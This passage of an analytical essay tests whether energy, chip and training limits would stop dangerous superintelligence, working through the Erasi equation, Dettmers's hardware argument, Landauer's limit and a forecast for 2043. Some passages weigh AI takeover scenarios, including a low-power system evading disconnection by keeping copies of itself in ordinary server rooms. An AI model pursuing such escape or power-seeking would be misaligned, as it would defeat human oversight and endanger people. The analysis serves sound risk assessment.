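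But AI could keep getting better at open-ended work while improving even faster at mathematics, so a gap between the two doesn't imply a limit on either. Some verifiable tasks are also dangerous. A break-in to a computer network either works or doesn't, so a model can practise on copies of the software until it succeeds. In thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI.

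Taking and keeping power over people who resist is largely open-ended, so Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger there than in mathematics or hacking. But the people resisting would have no adequate model of the situation either.

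## The Erasi equation: how much energy a superintelligence would need

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (2023) argue that a program as intelligent as a person would need far more electricity than any country can generate. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a superintelligence in the foreseeable future with today's kind of chip. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they reject the idea that only living things can have agency. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they had written that the energy use of such chips "will prevent" it. In the published version, they soften this to "a significant if not insurmountable barrier".

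They estimate the power needed with what they call the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Input | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E(brain) | Power that one human brain uses | 12 W |
| f | How many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| G | Number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match | 8 billion, or 1 |
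| s | How many times over it must surpass them | 3 |

The 3 comes from comparing our brains with those of chimpanzees, which are about a third the size. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a superintelligence would have to surpass us roughly as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

The equation gives a power requirement of 7.78 × 10^24 W, about 2% of the Sun's output, for a machine that surpasses all of humanity, and 9.7 × 10^14 W for one that surpasses only one person. Even the smaller figure is about 800 times what American power stations could generate in February 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10^12 W.

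Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values in the equation, as people do with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy from a series of guesses. But they expect any reasonable values to give an energy requirement orders of magnitude greater than the energy supply of a large industrial country.

### Where the inefficiency figure comes from

Nearly all of the result comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules:

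1. A simulation of 10 million neurons used 270 kW.
2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so it would need 2.7 MW.
3. A human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would need 2.7 GW.
4. Comparing 2.7 GW with the brain's 12 W, they conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient.
5. The simulation took more than eight hours to get through one second of brain activity, about 30,000 times slower than life. They multiply by 30,000 to correct for this and get 2.7 × 10^13.

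Step 4 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed figure, so both results should be a quarter as large. The corrected 2.4 × 10^14 W is still about 200 times American capacity, so the error alone doesn't change the conclusion.

The 12 W also cancels out, because Stiefel and Coggan divide by it to get f and the equation then multiplies by it again. This leaves 2.7 GW × 30,000, or 8.1 × 10^13 W, which is the power needed to run this particular simulation, scaled up to a human brain, in real time. A brain that used 12 kW would give the same answer, so the result depends on the power used by one kind of simulation and not on the brain's efficiency.

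The energy needed depends partly on the computer. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, while the supercomputer Frontier performed about 8 × 10^10, roughly 15 times as many.

The factor of 30,000 is also less fixed than it looks. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how researchers in 2025 used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate almost ten million neurons of mouse cortex, with detail down to the branches of each cell. Each second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to simulate, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). But most of the speed came from using a bigger machine. Fugaku draws around 30 MW, a hundred times as much as the Blue Brain simulation, so the energy per simulated second fell only about eightfold.

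Leaving out detail saves far more energy. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and nearly two minutes at 30 times a second, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Assuming each chip and its share of the machine drew 500 W, the model would need about 460 MW to run in real time at the lower firing rate. That is well over 100,000 times less than 8.1 × 10^13 W.

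Stiefel and Coggan reply that such simple neurons "will certainly not suffice", because real cells also process information in their branches, proteins and genes. They may be right if the aim is a faithful copy of a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it is unresolved which biological details such a copy needs. Published estimates of the computation required range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP per second.

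In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion connections. It ran on most of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that draws 42 MW in full operation according to TOP500. The simulation's connections never change, so it can't learn. Feng and colleagues built it to study disorders such as epilepsy, and it does no intellectual work. This supports Stiefel and Coggan's doubts about simplified brains and shows that a machine can do a huge amount of brain-like arithmetic without being intelligent.

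### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan insist that a machine carry out the same amount of computation as the brain, though it need not copy the brain's structure. They compare this to pulling a cart, where a car and an ox are very different but do the same work over a given distance.

The comparison between an ox and a car weakens the paper's argument. An ox pulling a cart also digests grass, fights infections and keeps itself warm, but we measure only the work done on the cart and don't expect a car to do the rest. A molecular simulation of a brain includes a lot of similar upkeep chemistry, and the value of f includes all of it as if it were thinking.

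Scaled up to a human brain and run in real time, the Blue Brain simulation would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP per second. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and it implies that a 12 W brain can erase at most about 4 × 10^21 bits per second. The simulation would therefore do about a hundred arithmetic steps for every bit the brain could erase. Thinking probably doesn't need all those steps, but this rough comparison doesn't prove it, because a brain might do some of its computing without erasing anything.

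For at least some tasks, the same result can be reached with very different amounts of computation. A person needs several minutes and billions of neurons to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a phone does it in under a millionth of a second. Stiefel and Coggan set aside successes in limited domains, such as chess or finding a way through a maze, so the disagreement is about whether the same is true of general intelligence.

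They allow that a machine that left out the biological detail might be a thousand times more efficient, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But for a machine that has to surpass one person, a thousandfold saving cuts the power needed from 9.7 × 10^14 W to 970 GW, which is less than American generating capacity. Correcting the error in step 4 lowers this to about 240 GW. On a computer as efficient as Frontier, it would be about 16 GW, though brain simulations spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and would probably not reach Frontier's full speed.

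### The equation with a different estimate of the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much arithmetic would be enough for a machine to do what the brain can do, whether or not it worked like a brain. One of his methods starts from the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

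He also scaled up estimates from artificial systems that do a similar job to the retina or the visual cortex to cover the whole brain, but gave these less weight. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He stressed that the science is far from settled. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher figures, from about 10^17 to 6 × 10^18.

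The equation also needs a figure for the chips. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026, after allowing for cooling, moving data and time when chips sit idle. With Carlsmith's and Sharma's figures, the Erasi equation becomes

power = (FLOP per second per brain × G × s) / (FLOP per joule)

For one person this is 10^15 × 3 / 10^12 = 3,000 W, about as much as an electric kettle. For all of humanity it is 24 TW (a terawatt is 10^12 W), more than the world's total energy use of about 20 TW. The table shows how much these results depend on the estimate of the brain. Its middle column is for a group of 50,000 because Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of experts.

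| FLOP per second to match one brain | Surpass 1 person threefold | Surpass 50,000 people threefold | Surpass 8 billion people threefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 30 W | 1.5 MW | 0.24 TW |
| 10^15 | 3 kW | 150 MW | 24 TW |
| 10^17 | 300 kW | 15 GW | 2,400 TW |
| 10^21 | 3 GW | 150 TW | 24 million TW |

Sharma's chip figure is cautious. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, says a 100 MW data centre full of its current Rubin chips can do 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^12 per joule. That would lower the middle estimates to about 1.9 kW for one person and 15 TW for humanity. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work, the chips do about 7 × 10^12 per joule, which would lower the estimates to 430 W and 3.4 TW. Both speeds are peaks that real programs rarely sustain.

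Tripling the computation may not triple any ability that matters. Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than brain size, and they also had language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. But if Stiefel and Coggan are right that a factor of three in computation separates apes from people who build rockets, another step of that size would take little energy.

### The largest data centres

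Stiefel and Coggan compared their result with national power grids. AI companies now have single sites that use as much electricity as a city. In early November 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised the figure in its database to 1,246 MW. This covers only the computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

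Epoch AI estimates many of these numbers from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It expects a site that Microsoft is building in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

At 10^12 FLOP per joule, Colossus 2 can do about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The number of chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip that does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives a total of about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The lower total would be enough for more than a million brains if a brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, about 12,000 if it takes 10^17, and only one if it takes 10^21.

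Colossus 2 does not necessarily contain a million minds, because a machine also needs enough memory, fast enough connections between chips, and software that somebody has to create. In machine learning, creating the software means training it. The Erasi equation leaves out training, which usually takes far more computation than producing a single answer. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and 10^19 to train.

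Training could therefore revive the energy objection if the brain's computing rate is high enough. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Colossus 2 could do about 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days, so developers could use a method that needed thousands of times more computation than a person does to learn the same things. But if a brain performs 10^21 FLOP per second, Colossus 2 would need more than twenty years to match thirty years of a brain's computation. Cottier (2026) reports in *Largest AI Data Center* that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that growth continued, the time needed would shrink quickly.

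### "No clever codes"

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated and rejected the proposal that clever algorithms could reduce the energy needed. They argued that "no clever codes will produce the same output as a human brain", because clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable, and so are not truly intelligent. They said that even building a footpath took more computational performance than the most advanced AI had in 2023.

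Coggan still holds much the same view. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) cite the Erasi equation again and write that no AI model even attempts the dynamical thinking that humans excel at. They want engineers to study how the brain runs on about 20 W, for instance by keeping most of its neurons silent most of the time. This is sensible advice even if the equation is wrong, because using less energy would make AI cheaper to run, though it would also make a dangerous system easier to power.

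In 2026, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with the equation. They ran in data centres like the 99 in Epoch AI's database, which have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. That is less than 2% of the American generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan cite. By their published figures, an AI would need 324 TW to equal one person, nearly 16,000 times the combined capacity of those 99 data centres.

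Either this work needs less than human intelligence, or the equation greatly overestimates the energy that intelligence needs. Stiefel and Coggan could argue for the first, since mathematics, like chess, is a formal game that people didn't evolve to play. That answer is consistent, and it fits the fact that AI is still much better at some kinds of work than at others.

But with that answer, the equation no longer supports Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon. A machine that fell short of their standard of intelligence could still be dangerous, as with Landgrebe and Smith's standard, and the equation can't show that it would need too much energy.

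### Must a dangerous system outthink everyone at once?

The energy argument still partly holds if a dangerous system has to surpass all of humanity. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, that would take more energy than the world now uses. Sharma, who assumes 10^16 FLOP per second for a brain, calculates that all the world's energy could power the equivalent of about two billion brains. In 2024, all data centres together used about 0.24% of that energy. Sharma still concludes that physical capacity isn't the main constraint on machine thinking, because even the present supply could support far more of it than people use.

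Setting G at 8 billion treats all of humanity as a single mind working on one problem. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, and say they want only a rough allowance for cooperation. But at any moment billions of people are asleep, at work or looking after children. If a machine attacks a bank, only the bank's defenders and the people who can help them in time matter.

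Small groups of people have already caused harm on a large scale. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that and other attacks. The attackers didn't have to outthink humanity, or even most computer security experts. NotPetya was not a catastrophe for humanity, but it shows that attackers can harm many more people than they have to outwit.

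A group of 50,000 experts is a harder test, and it fits Carlsmith's warning that the best organisations are much harder to beat than the best individual. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, surpassing such a group threefold would take 150 MW, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 can draw. At 10^17, it would take 15 GW, nearly the combined computing capacity of the 99 sites. It would be far out of reach only at 10^21, where it would take more than seven times the world's energy use.

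Keeping power over everyone would be harder than launching an attack, since more people would join the resistance over time, and they would have AI systems of their own. They would also benefit if the superintelligence needed a lot of electricity, because anyone with satellite images can find a gigawatt data centre, and its owner or the local power company can disconnect it. A system that ran on a few kilowatts would be much harder to find, and could keep copies of itself in ordinary server rooms around the world.

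## Chips and the laws of physics: how far computing can still improve

If chips keep improving, the same amount of electricity will support more and more machine thinking. But the computer scientist Tim Dettmers wrote in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, "will no longer improve meaningfully". He expected one or two more years of progress from larger training runs before further gains became physically infeasible, and he called superintelligence a fantasy.

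Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and developed popular methods for fitting AI models into less memory, knows this hardware well. He also thinks highly of current AI, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. But his definition of AGI includes economically useful physical work, and he expects robots to have little impact because the data to train them cost too much to collect. By this definition, a system that did better research than any scientist but couldn't sew a sleeve onto a T-shirt would not be AGI.

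### Why chips wait for data

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to move them from memory to its arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors make the multiplication much more efficient but help less with moving the data. A processor keeps a small memory, called a cache, right beside its arithmetic circuits, and larger caches further away. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the signals have further to go. Dettmers says a chip that did 10^19 FLOP per second would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

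NVIDIA's H100 chip can do up to 10^15 multiply-and-add steps per second with 8-bit numbers, but it can fetch only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). An 8-bit number takes up one byte, so the chip has to use each number it fetches about 300 times to run at full speed.

Large tables of numbers make this possible. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps and moves 3n² numbers (two tables in and one out), which is n/3 steps per number. If n is 900, the chip does 300 steps per number and is fully busy. If n is 100, it does only 33 and spends almost 90% of its time waiting for data.

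A chatbot with a single user uses far less of the chip's capacity, about 0.3%, because the chip fetches practically every number in the model for each token, using each one only once. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that each number fetched is used for all of them. But the chip also needs a separate record of every conversation. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the records of AI agents' long conversations strain the chip's fast memory, and operators have to move some of them to slower storage.

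### Gains that work only once

Dettmers says that GPUs reached their peak in performance per cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features that each help only once. One is lower precision, which means using fewer bits for each number. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Each time engineers halve the number of bits, the chip has half as much data to move and can run roughly twice as fast. AI models tolerate the rounding well, but two more halvings would leave a single bit, with only two values. Dettmers, who has studied which formats work best, says that any further change would either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory.

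Other features on his list are faster memory placed beside the chip and circuits designed to multiply tables of numbers. He expects gains from arranging chips better within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

This matters because of diminishing returns. Dettmers believes that in every field, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step up in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, and the first step costs $1 billion. If computation gets ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs $1 billion. If chips stop improving, the second step costs $10 billion, the third $100 billion and the fourth $1 trillion, and soon nobody can afford the next one.

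### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied a week later that the industry is nowhere near the limits of the chips it already has. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs, such as those for the models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and companies that run finished models often use less than 10%. He also says existing models were trained on old chips, so they don't yet show what the latest chips can do.

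Fu is also a vice-president of Together AI, which rents out AI chips and sells software that runs models faster. The company gains if customers believe that better software can get much more out of a chip, though that doesn't make his figures wrong.

But better use of chips is also a one-off gain. Raising the share of their capacity in use from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful computation by five. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, so even perfect efficiency would equal only one year of growth. Chips that run models are idle so often partly because they are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's complaint. Better programs can shorten the wait but can't eliminate it.

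Fu's point about old chips is stronger. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about ten days at 20% of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

Dettmers himself describes how better software could offer another way around the hardware limit. He says that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have matched the leading models without huge resources, and warns that software advances could turn expensive data centres into a liability. If models can improve that much without more hardware, a limit on hardware gives less protection against a dangerous model.

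### Have chips stopped improving?

Epoch AI has measured the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips. It defines performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

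Comparing NVIDIA's 2020 A100 with its 2025 GB300 is a stricter test, because the A100 already had the special multiplication circuits and the faster memory. The GB300 still gives about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar, a gain of 29% a year. So chips have kept improving since 2018, though this rate is well below 49%.

These are peak speeds, and a chip that is waiting for data doesn't reach its peak. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's TPU v6e chip does 4.7 times as many operations per second as the TPU v5e and costs Google 1.5 times as much. But its memory is only twice as fast. The cost of arithmetic is falling faster than the cost of moving data, as Dettmers says.

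The capacity to run AI agents depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Buying more of the same chips would have raised both equally, so each unit of raw computing power must have become about 1.8 times as useful for agents. Designers have evidently found better ways to move data. Dettmers expected such gains to continue into 2026 or 2027.

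### Better chips or more chips?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

Much of this growth comes from buying more chips. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. Similarly, shipments of Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom rose 65% in one quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Epoch AI also reports that in both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity and increased its computing power about fourfold.

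*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, each year the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold and their cost and power use doubled.

| What grew | Computing power | Amount bought | Improvement in the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips sold worldwide, per year | 2.5× | 1.7× the money | 1.5× per dollar |
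| Google's chips from Broadcom, in one quarter of 2026 | 2× | 1.65× the chips | 1.2× per chip |
| OpenAI's data centres, per year | 4× | 3× the power | 1.3× per watt |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | 2.5× | 2× the money and power | 1.25× per dollar or watt |

In every row, buying more chips contributed more than improving them. Dettmers is therefore right that better chips alone can't sustain the industry's present pace for long. But if spending stayed flat and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the computing power sold each year would still grow tenfold in less than six years.

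Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years runs to December 2027, so it could still come true. AI made its breakthroughs in mathematics in the first of those years. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Dettmers could point out that the index has risen in a straight line while training compute has grown exponentially, as his rule predicts. But the size of an index point is arbitrary, and a straight line on the index doesn't show whether the harm a model could do rises steadily or in jumps.

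### How signal delay limits a training run

Buying more chips eventually stops helping with a single training run, because some of the work has to be done in sequence. Training goes in steps, and each step can start only after the previous one ends. Within a step, the model processes a batch of examples one layer at a time, and corrections then pass back through the layers one at a time in reverse order.

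Suppose a training run takes 100 million steps, the model has 1,000 layers, and the developers allow three months. Each step goes through the layers twice, once forward and once backward, so the chips must process 2 × 10^11 layers one after another in about 7.8 million seconds. That leaves 39 millionths of a second for each. Extra chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but the layers must still be processed in order, and signals between chips take time to pass through cables and switches. Larger runs usually have more layers and more steps, so the time available for each layer shrinks until it is shorter than the signal delay.

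Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this for three-month runs. They found two limits:

- Above about 10^28 FLOP, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data. If developers double the number of chips that share a batch, each chip does half as much arithmetic but still has to receive nearly as many corrections.
- Above about 10^31 FLOP, signal delay makes a three-month run infeasible even if the developers accept a lot of waste.

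If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach 10^28 FLOP around mid-2027 and 10^31 in late 2031. Better connections between chips might raise the limits by up to two orders of magnitude. Beyond that, developers would need wider models with fewer layers, or larger batches and therefore fewer steps.

Larger batches help only up to a point, because the corrections from a batch are an estimate, and once the estimate is good enough, more examples add little. A common approximation for the improvement from one step is

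improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B / b)

where b is the batch size and B is a constant for a model at a given stage of training. A batch of size B gives half the maximum and a batch nine times as large gives 90%, so nine times the work brings only 1.8 times the progress. B does grow as models improve. But by one estimate in the paper, the useful batch size grows only with the sixth root of the compute, so a run a thousand times larger could use batches only about three times as large.

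These limits apply to training one model in a single run, and a run that lasts a year has more time to complete the same sequence of steps. Once the model is trained, its copies can work on separate problems with little communication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also say that unexpected new algorithms could change their results.

### Landauer's limit

The ultimate ceiling for ordinary computers comes from the physics of heat. Before a machine erases a bit, the bit can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow disorder to vanish, so the machine has to pass it on to its surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum amount in 1961:

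E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses this to calculate a ceiling on computing efficiency. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it loses 8 bits. The paper adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. Dividing 3 × 10^20 bits per joule by 10 bits per operation gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The paper puts the best chips at about 10^13, slightly above NVIDIA's figure for Rubin, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

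Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and a typical gate erases a bit because it takes in two bits and puts out one. With 300 erasures per operation, the ceiling drops to about 10^18 FLOP per joule, which is still a hundred thousand times more efficient than today's chips.

The ceiling may also be higher. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases almost nothing and Landauer's limit hardly applies to it. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

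Current chip technology has a nearer limit. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that today's kind of chip can become about 200 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate that OpenAI's figures imply, that would take about two decades. This is much longer than Dettmers's one or two years, though the last gains would probably be the hardest.

### Software and the number of chips

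Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation were equally useful in both, the software would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

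The guess for GPT-6, which appeared in 2026, now looks much too high, because Colossus 2 would need more than a year at full speed to do 10^29 FLOP. If we use Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the gap to a human learner is less than 3 orders of magnitude, and the range becomes roughly 7 to 13. The second part of the estimate is close to guesswork, since nobody knows how efficient learning can get.

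Companies could also make more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 5 orders of magnitude more power. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9. But the 3,000-fold increase would take most of the sunlight that reaches the ground, leaving very little for crops, so people would presumably object long before then.

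Forethought estimates that there is room for about 23 orders of magnitude of growth in computing on Earth: 12 from software, 6 from chips and 5 from production. It calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also warns that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether physical limits would soon stop growth in an economy automated by AI. They accept that some limit must stop growth eventually, but complain that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how soon. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the energy in the sunlight that falls on Earth, and that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold.

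At 2% growth a year, close to the recent rate, energy use would take about 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so this limit would not matter this century. If the economy grew 30% a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, and energy efficiency didn't improve, the same increase would take only 26 years. But they expect such growth only if AI can do most human work. The world would reach the energy limit this century only after machines had become extremely capable, too late for the limit to prevent an encounter.

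### Which limits could come in time?

| Limit | Distance from 2026 levels |
| --- | --- |
| Using existing chips fully | about 5× in training, 10× or more in running models |
| Data movement in a three-month training run | about 20× the largest known run |
| Energy efficiency of chips of the present kind | about 200× |
| Sunlight on Earth | about 1,000× the world's energy use |
| Signal delay in a three-month training run | about 20,000× the largest known run |
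| Landauer's limit | 100,000× to 3 million× |

Landauer's limit can't keep machines below the danger threshold. Brains are subject to it too, and at Carlsmith's middle estimate a brain is only about five times as efficient as the best chips. A machine near the limit could do many thousands of times as much computation per joule as a brain. The limit on available sunlight can't keep machines below the threshold either, since a single one-gigawatt data centre may already be enough to outthink tens of thousands of people.

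The limits on training are closer and more uncertain. At Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, a run of 10^28 FLOP equals the computation in 10,000 human lifetimes of learning, and Grok 4's run equalled about 500. Data movement could therefore prevent dangerous AI if such a system needs far more than 10,000 lifetimes of computation and nobody finds a more efficient way for it to learn. If a brain performs 10^21 FLOP per second, one lifetime takes about 10^30 FLOP, and the limit of 10^31 would leave room for only about ten such lifetimes. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would still fit below it.

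Developers can still go beyond 10^28 FLOP, but they waste more of their chips' time and pay more for each gain. Epoch AI expects similar pressure on running models, with a shortage of computing power for long agent tasks pushing up the price of the best models. It also expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best.

If chips never improved again, companies would still own millions of them and could keep looking for better software. Dettmers gives good reasons to expect progress to get more expensive, but a dangerous system would remain feasible as long as somebody could pay for it.

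## The forecast of under one per cent by 2043: costs, robots and chip supply

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. By this they mean AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour.

Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which supplied the definition. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI within twenty years and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%.

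These figures imply an average yearly chance of about 0.02% until 2043, 0.3% in the following decade and 1% for the rest of the century. The forecast therefore supports the view that the technology won't arrive soon, but not that it never will.

### Ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043. They estimate the probability of each one assuming that those above it have been met, and the last column gives the running product.

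| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
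| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The second condition is less obvious than the others. A program that plays Go can practise against itself millions of times a day, because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. Nobody can simulate a swimming lesson with a child as accurately. Sanders therefore worries that an AI swimming instructor would have to learn from real children, one lesson after another, and that an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years before 2043 to learn every job of this kind.

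The last five conditions can be met even if disasters occur, as long as the disasters don't delay transformative AGI past 2043. For example, the forecast gives a roughly 10% chance of a severe depression within twenty years and assumes that about half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. "AI itself" is on the list because an expensive superintelligence might warn people to slow down.

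### From a brain to $25 an hour

The running-cost condition has the lowest probability, 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Their figure is high because they allow about a million FLOP for each signal that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the whole brain was 10^15 FLOP per second.

Suppose an H100 chip does about 10^15 FLOP per second and costs about $2.50 an hour to rent. Matching a brain that does 10^20 FLOP per second would take 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour, or $2.5 million an hour if the brain does 10^21. The price would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour.

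Better chips could provide part of that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined a future chip, the X100, that is a hundred times as cost-effective as the H100. NVIDIA's chips improved by 29% a year between the A100 and the GB300, and at that rate a hundredfold improvement would take about 18 years. The remaining factor of 100 to 1,000 has to come from software that needs less computation than a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an early AGI might need from 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP per second, and most of that range is far too expensive.

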